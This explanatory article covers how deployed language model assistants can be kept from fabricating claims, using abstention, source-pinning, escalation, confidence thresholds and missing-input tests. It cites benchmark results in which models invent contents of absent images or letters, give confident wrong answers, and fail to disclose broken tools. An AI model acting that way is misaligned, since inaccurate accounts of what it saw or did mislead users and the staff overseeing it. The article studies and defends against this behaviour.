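# Abstention, source-pinning and escalation: how deployed language model assistants can be kept from making things up

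## Fabricated claims and the three patterns meant to prevent them

A language model assistant answers questions using a model that has learned from a large body of writing how to continue text. Companies and public bodies use these assistants to answer customers, tenants and staff, often from a stock of documents. They write just as fluently when they have no information to base an answer on. Suppose a tenant attaches a landlord's letter and asks for a summary, but the upload fails and the model receives none of the text. The assistant summarises the letter anyway, saying that the rent goes up on 1 April and that the tenant has 28 days to object. The details and tone are plausible for such a letter, so the tenant cannot tell from the reply that the assistant never saw the letter.

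Researchers usually call made-up output hallucination, a word that covers several different faults. *Fabrication* is narrower. It means stating a specific claim, quotation or citation as fact without support from anything the assistant has read or reliably knows. Developers have three main defences against it. The assistant can decline to answer and say so (*abstention*). It can tie each claim to a passage in a real document, with a program to check the connection (*source-pinning*). Or it can ask the user a question or hand the case to a member of staff (*escalation*).

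### Fabrication, error and faithfulness

An assistant makes an ordinary error when it mishandles the right material, for example by copying "28 days" as "23" or adding up three service charges wrongly. When it fabricates, it has no such material to start from. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular assistants in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Good answers would have been "Production Guild of Great Britain" or "I don't know".

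A fabricated claim can also be true by accident. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, but all of those guesses are fabricated, including the correct one. Most tests in the research count falsehoods, so they score a lucky guess as a success.

Similarly, a faithful answer is not always true. An answer is *faithful* when the source supports what it claims, and true when the claim matches the facts. Suppose a housing association's assistant answers tenants' questions from policy documents. The repairs policy on file promises a visit within 28 days, but the board cut that to 14 last month and nobody replaced the file. An answer of "28 days" would be faithful but wrong. An assistant that says "14 days" with no document behind it gives a true but unfaithful answer, and the same habit of answering without a source will later produce a wrong number. Software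 can compare an answer with the file but cannot tell that the file is out of date, so whoever maintains the documents has to check that.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, makes a similar but slightly different distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. In its example of the intrinsic kind, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. But a summary can be unfaithful without contradicting its source, for example by adding a deadline to a letter that mentions none. Anyone testing an assistant on documents therefore has to look for additions as well as contradictions.

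### Where an invented claim can enter

A deployed assistant is a chain of parts, only one of which is the model. The examples in the table come from the illustrative housing association.

| Part | What it does | How an invented claim gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator's text setting out the model's job, tone and limits | "Always give the tenant an answer" leaves no room for "I don't know" |
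| Extraction | Converts a file such as a PDF or spreadsheet into the text the model receives | A scanned page yields no text, or a table loses its column headings, and the model fills the gap |
| Retrieval | Searches a document collection and places the passages found in the model's input | The search returns the leaseholders' policy for a tenant's question, or returns nothing |
| Tools | Programs the model can call, such as a rent-account lookup | The call fails and the model writes a plausible balance |
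| Model | Writes the answer | It supplies from general patterns whatever the input lacks |
| Gate | Ordinary program code outside the model that can block, replace or reroute an answer | It lets an unsupported answer through because nobody wrote a check for it |

Some of these gaps are hard for both the user and the model to notice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that a tool's response is added to the conversation as a message before the model runs again. A failed lookup may therefore reach the model as an empty message or a line of error text among messages with real content. The same document notes that ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The model may no longer see a tenancy agreement pasted in at the start of a long chat, even if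 no upload failed.

In every row, the model writes the invented sentence, but the problem often began earlier, when the facts were available to ordinary code. With the landlord's letter, the server had recorded the failed upload before the model generated any text.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, give the most developed account of why a model fills such gaps. They attribute it partly to the first stage of training and partly to how developers score the trained model.

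Pretraining adjusts a model until its predictions of the next word fit a huge body of text. The 2026 paper asks what would happen if that text contained no falsehoods whatever. Errors would still appear, and the proof goes by way of a simpler task. Call the set of valid texts V and the set of plausible but false ones E. Build a test in which half the items come from the real text, and so are valid, and half are random picks from E. Use the language model as the examinee, and count it as marking a text "valid" whenever it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. Write err_iiv for the share of the test it gets wrong (iiv for "is it valid?") and err for the probability that the model, left to write freely, produces something in E. Then:

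err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from comparing a false text's share of the test with its share of the model's output. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model marks it valid, the marking rule means it makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output, which is over twice as much. Valid texts that the model rates too low require a separate step, which uses δ, the gap between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that fall above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make that gap small, which is a weak form of *calibration*, a match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. So if much of the real text falls below the cut-off, about as much of the model's output must fall there too. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, and the rest is false.

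Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no regularity in language helps to tell the right date from the wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler floor: a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, and those appear often in the data. The derivation builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of items seen only once in it.

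Academic references fit less neatly. Few should be one-offs, since web pages, CVs and other papers repeat them, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. The paper suggests this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is a good reason to distrust any citation an assistant produces from memory.

The landlord's letter is a limiting case because it never appeared in the training data. Thousands of similar letters did, so the model can write a convincing letter but has no information about what the real one says.

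Fabrication is still not inevitable in a finished assistant. The theorem concerns models fresh from pretraining, and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors. Later training reduces fabrication, and the second half of the account explains why it doesn't eliminate it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, report accuracy, giving one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and a developer who picks models by accuracy will tend to pick the ones that guess. When Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks, they found that the vast majority graded this way.

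Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it made nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the newer model ranks higher, with −4 points per 100 questions against −51.

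The newer model answered 48% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 26% of all questions, so more than half of its answers were false. For o4-mini the figure was about three quarters. Abstention prevented many errors, mostly by reducing the number of answers, and the remaining answers were still poor. Both models are long out of date, so the numbers are useful for understanding scoring rather than for measuring current assistants.

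The arithmetic behind the scoring explanation is beyond dispute, and so is the prevalence of accuracy scores, but the evidence that scoring causes fabrication is weaker. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but shape which models and methods developers keep. The paper's experiment shows that stating the penalty for errors in the question changes which method scores best. That is evidence about incentives, but the experiment did not test whether a model retrained under new scoring would fabricate less. Whether or not the causal claim holds, a high benchmark score is no evidence to someone building an assistant that a model will admit it has nothing to go on. Asking it to do so may not be enough either. The 2025 preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three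 attempts.

### What developers ask of an unsure model

The companies that train these models have published rules that conflict with how the scoreboards grade answers. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI asks the model to express uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does, and to do so more plainly as the doubt or the stakes rise. When the user's intent is unclear, the model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the annoyance of being asked a question.

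In one worked example, similar to the failed upload, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In OpenAI's approved reply, the assistant explains that the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medicine. Guessing ibuprofen breaks the rule, and so does replying only "I can't answer that", because it doesn't tell the user how to get an answer.

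OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, regrouping it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A new section covers the use of context such as files, memories and tool results. When that context is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) from the German IT site KIberblick. Its example is an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the old and new texts and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice.

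Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Neither approach guarantees an operator that a model will behave as intended. OpenAI states in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of its Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect it, so an operator who needs the behaviour every time has to build it into the system around the model.

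### Matching each pattern to a failure

In abstention, the assistant declines to answer all or part of a question and says why. It may have been unable to read the source, because the file did not arrive or page 3 is a scan with no text in it, or it may have read the source and not found the answer. Partial abstention is often more useful. If the policy explains how to report a broken boiler but does not cover compensation, the illustrative housing assistant can tell a tenant how to report the boiler and decline to state the compensation.

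Source-pinning is meant to prevent claims that are not in the source. Each factual claim must carry a pointer to a passage in an existing document, and something other than the model must check that pointer. Without the check, a model can invent "clause 7.2" as easily as it can invent a deadline, because it generates both as text. Even a sound pointer ensures only that the claim is faithful to the source, so an assistant that quotes the old 28-day repairs policy still passes every check.

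Escalation is for questions or sources that can be read in more than one way. Suppose a tenant asks whether dogs are allowed, and the answer depends on which of two kinds of tenancy they have. If the assistant picks one, it could cite the policy accurately and still mislead the tenant. Asking the tenant which kind they have resolves this. If two current policies contradict each other, the tenant can't resolve the conflict, and the assistant should refer the case to a housing officer.

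Real cases often need more than one pattern. After the failed upload, the assistant should decline to summarise the letter and ask the tenant to send it again. The model doesn't have to judge when to do this, because a gate can check the upload record and block the summary. Abstention is harder to get right when the file opens properly but the policy only partly answers the question, because someone must then decide how likely an answer has to be correct before the assistant gives it.

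## Deciding how sure an assistant must be before it answers

The builders of an assistant that can decline to answer should first settle the rule for when it does so, because the prompts, checks and staffing all depend on it. The illustrative housing association's assistant receives 1,000 questions a week. Suppose it gets 900 right and 100 wrong when it answers them all. If the association then makes it withhold the 200 answers that look least certain, it sends out 800, of which 780 are right and 20 are wrong.

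*Coverage*, the share of questions the assistant answers, has fallen from 100% to 80%. *Selective risk*, the share of its answers that are wrong, has fallen from 10% to 2.5%. But tenants now get 780 right answers instead of 900, so 120 of the 200 withheld answers (60%) would have been right. Declining a question that the assistant would have answered correctly is called *over-abstention*.

The association can't tell from coverage and selective risk alone whether the change was worth making. An assistant that answered one easy question a week and declined the other 999 could have a selective risk of zero and still be useless. The association also has to decide how many right answers it would give up to avoid one wrong answer.

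### The price of an error

Let a right answer score 1 point, declining score 0, and a wrong answer lose L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

That is above zero when p × (1 + L) is greater than L, so the assistant should answer only when

p > L / (1 + L)

The fraction on the right is the *confidence threshold*. If errors carry no penalty, as under the accuracy scoring that rewards guessing, both L and the threshold are 0. If an error loses as much as a right answer gains, L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold rises to 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9.

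Kalai and colleagues also give an equivalent version in which a right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns t. Answering then has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t, and the matching penalty for an error is L = t/(1 − t). Operators may find it easier to choose a threshold than a penalty, but choosing one sets the other. An operator who insists on 90% certainty is treating a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a right answer is good.

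In the housing example, 120 of the 200 withheld answers would have been right and 80 would have been wrong. Withholding them was worthwhile only if 80 × L is more than 120, which means a wrong answer must do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The formula gives the same result, since at L = 1.5 the threshold is 60%, the share of the withheld answers that would have been right.

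| Illustrative policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 900 | 100 | 0 | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| Decline 200 | 780 | 20 | 200 | 760 | 720 | 600 |
| Decline the worst 100 of those 200 | 870 | 30 | 100 | 840 | 780 | 600 |

The bottom row shows the result if half of the 200 doubtful answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. Declining only the weaker half beats declining all 200 at penalties of 1 and 3. At a penalty of 9 the two policies tie, because the stronger half's 90% chance of being right is exactly the threshold for answering. Telling good answers from bad ones can therefore help more than declining more often. If the association instead declined 200 answers at random, it would lose about 180 right ones and 20 wrong ones, and 10% of the remaining answers would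 still be wrong.

L also varies between questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A tenant given the wrong office hours wastes a bus fare, but a tenant given the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction may lose their home. The association can set a higher threshold for questions about eviction than for those about office hours if its software can recognise the topic.

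The formula also has no penalty for declining to answer, though declining usually has a drawback, since it may take up staff time. If the penalty for declining is c points, the threshold drops to (L − c)/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points for an error and half a point for a refusal, the assistant should answer when it is more than 62.5% sure, instead of 75%. If a refusal reliably leads the tenant to a correct answer from a person, c can be negative and the threshold rises.

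### Telling the model what an error costs

The simplest way to apply a threshold is to state it in the prompt and have the model estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The "closed rubric" prompt contained only the question, while the "open rubric" prompt also gave the score for abstaining, set at levels equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

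They also tested a simple check in both conditions. The model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it replies "I don't know". When the penalty stated in the prompt is 0, abstaining can't score better than answering, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead.

These are the average scores per question at penalties of 0 and 1.

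| Model | Closed rubric, penalty 0 | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
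| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. A developer who ranks methods by accuracy would therefore reject it. Once a model loses a point for each error, the check helps all four models, and under the open rubric it helps at every penalty tested.

Both closed-rubric columns score the same answers, so subtracting one from the other gives the share of wrong answers. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's right answers fell from about 71% to 61% of questions, and its wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. Its coverage fell from 99% to 70% and its selective risk from 28% to 13%. The check lost 10 right answers in every 100 questions and prevented 19 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined about a third of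 the questions unprompted, gained less, with selective risk falling from about 45% to 37%.

At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. A model that judged its own chances accurately could not average below zero, because it would answer only above the threshold, where each answer has a positive expected score. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right. The models did respond to the instruction, abstaining more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they were too confident in the answers they still gave.

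A smaller comparison in the same paper suggests that at least one model was fairly good at declining questions it would have got wrong. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When it was told in the prompt that only correct answers counted, it declined 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. For every 100 questions, it answered about 62 more, which added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones.

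Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the results are a poor guide to which model is best. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real prompts. An operator can state one for them, but the four negative scores make it unwise to rely on the model to keep to it. A gate that compares a measure of confidence with the threshold is safer.

### How often current models answer when they should decline

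All four models in that experiment now have stronger successors. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests newer models with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 open-answer questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version introduced in October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort first for accuracy, with 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

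The firm defines that hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate covers only questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 4% means that Gemini 4 Carbon answered 4% of those questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the rest, not that 4% of its answers were wrong.

Hallucination rate and selective risk can differ widely, as they do for Claude Fable 5.2. It got about 79% of all the questions right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right. Its selective risk, leaving partial answers aside, is only about 13%, or 12 wrong out of 91 answered. Someone who read 57% as the chance that a given answer is false would overestimate that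 chance by a factor of more than four.

A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined everything would score 0%. Operators therefore also need to consider accuracy and their own L. At a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 points per 100 questions, worse than if it had answered nothing. Gemini 4 Carbon would stay above zero at that penalty, with an accuracy of only 30%. However, not every operator could choose it at launch, because Google first offered it only to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The same was true of its predecessor, whose overall gains Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes partly to fewer hallucinations.

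Newer models don't always abstain better. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. If a wrong answer loses one point and a right answer gains one, the extra right and wrong answers cancel out, and both models have a net score of about 43. If a wrong answer lost three points, the older model would come out ahead, with −0.6 against −4.2.

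By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by four points, so Astra did not cut its errors merely by answering fewer questions.

Scores have generally risen. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the leader scored 13 points and only four of 40 models scored above zero. Fable 5.2 has since scored 67 on a version that is harder for most models because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

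These questions test memory, but the housing assistant is supposed to answer from documents. RefusalBench, a separate benchmark, covers refusal when the documents are defective. Specialist subjects can also expose weaknesses that a broad test hides. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of knowledge and reasoning in Islamic law, found severe miscalibration in every model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention rate was slightly elevated, but still only 3.66%.

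### Where a confidence score can come from

A gate needs a confidence score to compare with the threshold. The simplest way to get one is to have the model add a few words to its answer, such as "confidence: 85%", but such statements have often been unreliable. Kalai and colleagues report that, as of mid-2025, most models had calibration errors (gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy) above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

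A confidence score used to decide whether an assistant should answer mainly needs to rank good answers above bad ones, so it can be useful even when poorly calibrated. If answers scored at 95% are right 80% of the time, and those scored at 85% are right 50% of the time, the operator can set the cut-off at 90% to allow only the more reliable group. If the model scores every answer at 95%, no cut-off can separate the good answers from the bad.

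Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain where the model's supplier exposes them. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability. Multiplying or averaging these gives a score for the whole answer. The score depends on the wording as well as the fact, so "14 days" and "two weeks" split the probability that belongs to a single answer. Later training can also distort the score. Pretrained models are often well calibrated, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained not to hallucinate can be expected to be poorly calibrated.

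An operator can avoid the wording problem by running the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean. Invented details tend to vary from run to run, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday. But a model can repeat a mistake, as DeepSeek-V3 did when counting letters. If a model always gives one of two wrong numbers, two independent runs will agree at least half the time. Catching more errors this way takes more samples, and each one adds cost and delay. The two-answer check above already needs three model calls, two to answer and one to compare.

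Agreement between different models is a more reliable sign that an answer is correct than agreement between repeated answers from one model, since models from separate developers are less likely to share a quirk such as miscounting letters. Using several models costs at least as much as asking one repeatedly, and the operator has to maintain connections to several suppliers. The models may still have learned the same error from the same web pages.

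No form of agreement will catch an outdated document, since every sample from every model will repeat the same old figure.

### Fitting the threshold on held-out questions

Because raw scores are unreliable as probabilities, an operator should choose the cut-off by testing it. The housing association could collect several hundred real questions, have housing officers write the correct answers, and run the assistant on all of them. For each possible cut-off, it would count how many answers the assistant would send and how many of those are wrong. It would then pick the cut-off that lets the most answers through while keeping selective risk below a target. The association must not have used these questions to write or tune the prompts, or the results will overstate the assistant's accuracy.

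The error rate in a small sample can be well below the true rate by chance, and a Clopper-Pearson upper bound allows for that. At the 95% level, the bound is the highest true error rate at which a sample would have so few errors 5% of the time. If 5 of 200 answers are wrong, the observed rate is 2.5% and the bound is about 5.2%. If 20 of 800 are wrong, the observed rate is the same but the bound falls to about 3.6%. An association that wants to promise no more than 4% errors can therefore do so only with the larger sample.

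When developers try many cut-offs, the one that looks best may simply have been the luckiest. The standard correction, a union bound, divides the permitted chance of failure among all the cut-offs tried. With ten candidates and an overall 5% chance of failure, each cut-off gets only 0.5%. For 20 errors in 800 answers, that raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3.6% to about 4.3%, above the promised 4%.

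Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, applied this method to quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad. Language models sometimes misquote these texts, and an invented verse is a serious matter for a believer. The researchers started from a 2025 competition, IslamicEval, in which systems had to label every quoted span and could not abstain. They collected seven model outputs for each span, combining published results with their own runs on models from different families. They then scored each span by how far the seven disagreed with the majority and abstained when disagreement was high. They set the cut-off using a 60/40 split of the labelled data and a Clopper-Pearson bound with the union correction.

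Declining 14% of the spans raised accuracy above that of the competition's reference system. Declining 44% brought accuracy on the rest to 94%, and the statistical bound supported operating points near that level. The method needed no retraining, so an operator could add it to an existing assistant, but reaching 94% accuracy meant leaving nearly half the spans unanswered. The comparison with the competition is only approximate because the labels for the official test set are not public. Rushdi and colleagues had to use the development set and treat the leaderboard scores as reference lines. Their guarantee is a bound calculated from the calibration sample, so it is unclear how well the cut-off would work on other data.

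The bound carries over to future questions only if they resemble the calibration questions. A set that the housing association collected in July, for example, would contain few questions about frozen pipes. A new model version, a reworded prompt, a revised policy or a change to the search can also suddenly change the relation between score and accuracy. When the search returns only irrelevant results, for instance, models tend to decline even questions they could have answered correctly. After any such change, the association needs fresh labelled questions and a new cut-off.

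The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If 50 tenants ask about the same rent letter, the assistant will probably get all 50 right or all 50 wrong, so checking all 50 answers gives the association little more information than checking one. Mistakes in the officers' answer key cause errors in the bound.

Even a valid bound limits only the average error rate across all answers. Suppose that 50 of the association's 800 answers concern eviction and that 10 of those are wrong. Overall selective risk is still 2.5%, but for answers about eviction it is 20%. Topics with a high L therefore need their own labelled questions and their own cut-off. A rare topic may never supply enough questions for a useful bound, in which case it is safer to send every question on that topic to a member of staff.

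A cut-off is also unsuitable when the assistant never received the document. Seven models might produce much the same summary of a standard rent-increase letter that none of them had seen, and their agreement would give the summary a high score. In such cases, the system should instead check the upload record to decide whether the assistant should answer.

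## Detecting a missing or unreadable source

Researchers and developers use *missing-input tests* to check whether models notice that a source is missing. The tests ask about a file, image or tool that the model never received, and the correct response is to point out that it is missing. If models did this reliably, operators could leave the problem to them. Results have improved since early 2025, but some newer models have done worse than the ones they replaced.

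### What models do when the input is missing

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. Their test set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, number plates and circuit diagrams. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, received the questions with no other instructions. On average, they confidently described an image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

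Small changes in wording made this worse. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described non-existent images 90% to 100% of the time. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question also raised the rate sharply. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat products than when the researchers called them from software, but with that line added the rates were similar. The line resembles the information applications send with real images. An application that adds an attachment count when the tenant presses "send", before confirming that the files arrived, could therefore make the model more likely to invent the letter.

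The 60% figure is approximate because of how the researchers graded the replies. They had GPT-5 judge whether each reply mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty, and they counted every other reply as a fabrication. That count would include a refusal on safety grounds that never mentioned the image, and leave out an invented description that contained the word "probably".

Invented content can also be alarming. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, all absent, 200 times per kind, with the attachment line in the prompt. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them and included heart attacks and melanoma.

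Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. On six widely used image and video benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the pictures. A small text-only model, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays, scored more than 10% higher than radiologists. The same could happen with documents. If nearly all the rent letters in the housing association's test set give the same notice period, an assistant that never opens them will still score well on questions about notice periods.

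OpenAI's published results show how much training can help and how unstable the improvement can be. In one test, the company removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often the model answered anyway. In another, the model's web-browsing tool returned an error on every call. The first two rows below come from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the last two from the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

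| Model | Answered despite missing image | Failed the broken-tool test |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 9% | 11% |
| gpt-5.1-thinking | 34.1% (lenient format), 34.3% (strict format) | 9.4% |
| gpt-5.2-thinking | 54% (lenient format), 88.8% (strict format) | 9.1% |

Before the first of these tests, OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with missing content and disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish them. The drop from 87% to 9% is large, but the training tasks closely resembled the test. The later card split the missing-image questions by output format, so comparing rows within a pair is safer than comparing rows across pairs.

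The failure rate for missing images then rose again. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict output rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer. GPT-5.2 followed the format and made up a number. But its failure rate also rose by about 20 percentage points where the format left room for an explanation, so strict rules cannot be the whole cause. In an assistant, every required field needs a permitted value meaning "not available", because a form that accepts only a number in the "new rent" box pushes the model towards inventing one.

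Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of the share of deceptive replies in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Deceptive replies include fabricated facts and false reports of tool results. Both trends can be true because missing images probably make up little of that traffic. In the housing association example, suppose 10 of the week's 1,000 questions come with a file that never loaded, and the model invents the contents half the time. That adds five fabricated answers, or 0.5% of the total, but a tenant whose upload fails has a 50% chance of getting one.

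This makes the method in two of OpenAI's later cards, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), less useful here. For each card, OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. Fabricated facts appeared to rise in the GPT-5.5 estimates, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had produced false positives. On a separate set of health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that might be missing.

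OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also reports a broken-tool test. The model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its final message does not disclose this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so the improvement comes from the model itself. However, a tenfold ratio could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, and an operator needs the failure rate for its own files and tools.

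Anthropic tests its models with two sets of 500 prompts. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results, one set contains requests for work that needs tools the model doesn't have, such as running code or querying a database. The other contains references to missing attachments or unfilled template placeholders. Anthropic reports the share of responses without fabrications, so higher is better. The summary gives a score of 84.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, which means that about 15 in every 100 responses contained fabrications.

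*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those models, lists fewer hallucinated inputs among the improvements of Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, but adds that the new model was still somewhat behind Opus 5 on some of the listed measures. An operator who upgrades should therefore rerun a missing-input test instead of assuming that the newer model handles absent files better.

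### Building the read-status record

Ordinary code can establish most of the facts these models missed. Before calling the model, the program fills in a record for each file.

| Question | How the program finds out | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the file arrive? | It checks the upload log and the file size | The connection dropped, leaving an empty file |
| Did it open? | It checks whether the extractor finished without an error | The PDF needs a password |
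| Did it yield text? | It counts the characters on each page | Page 3 is a scan with no text in it |
| Did the model get all of it? | It compares the text extracted with the text in the model's input | A 90-page agreement exceeds the input limit |
| Do the pages add up? | It compares the file's page count with the pages extracted, and with any "page 2 of 4" printed on them | The tenant photographed three of the four pages |

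The fourth check has to run on every turn, since the application may cut earlier files from a long chat. The program should also look for the opposite mismatch, where the tenant writes "I've attached the letter" but the upload log is empty.

Tools need a similar record. A rent-account lookup can fail, succeed but find nothing, or return only some of the entries. If all three results reach the model as a short or empty message, it cannot distinguish a tenant who owes nothing from an accounts server that is down.

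From these answers the program gives each source one of three statuses: unread, partial or complete. "Complete" means only that no check failed.

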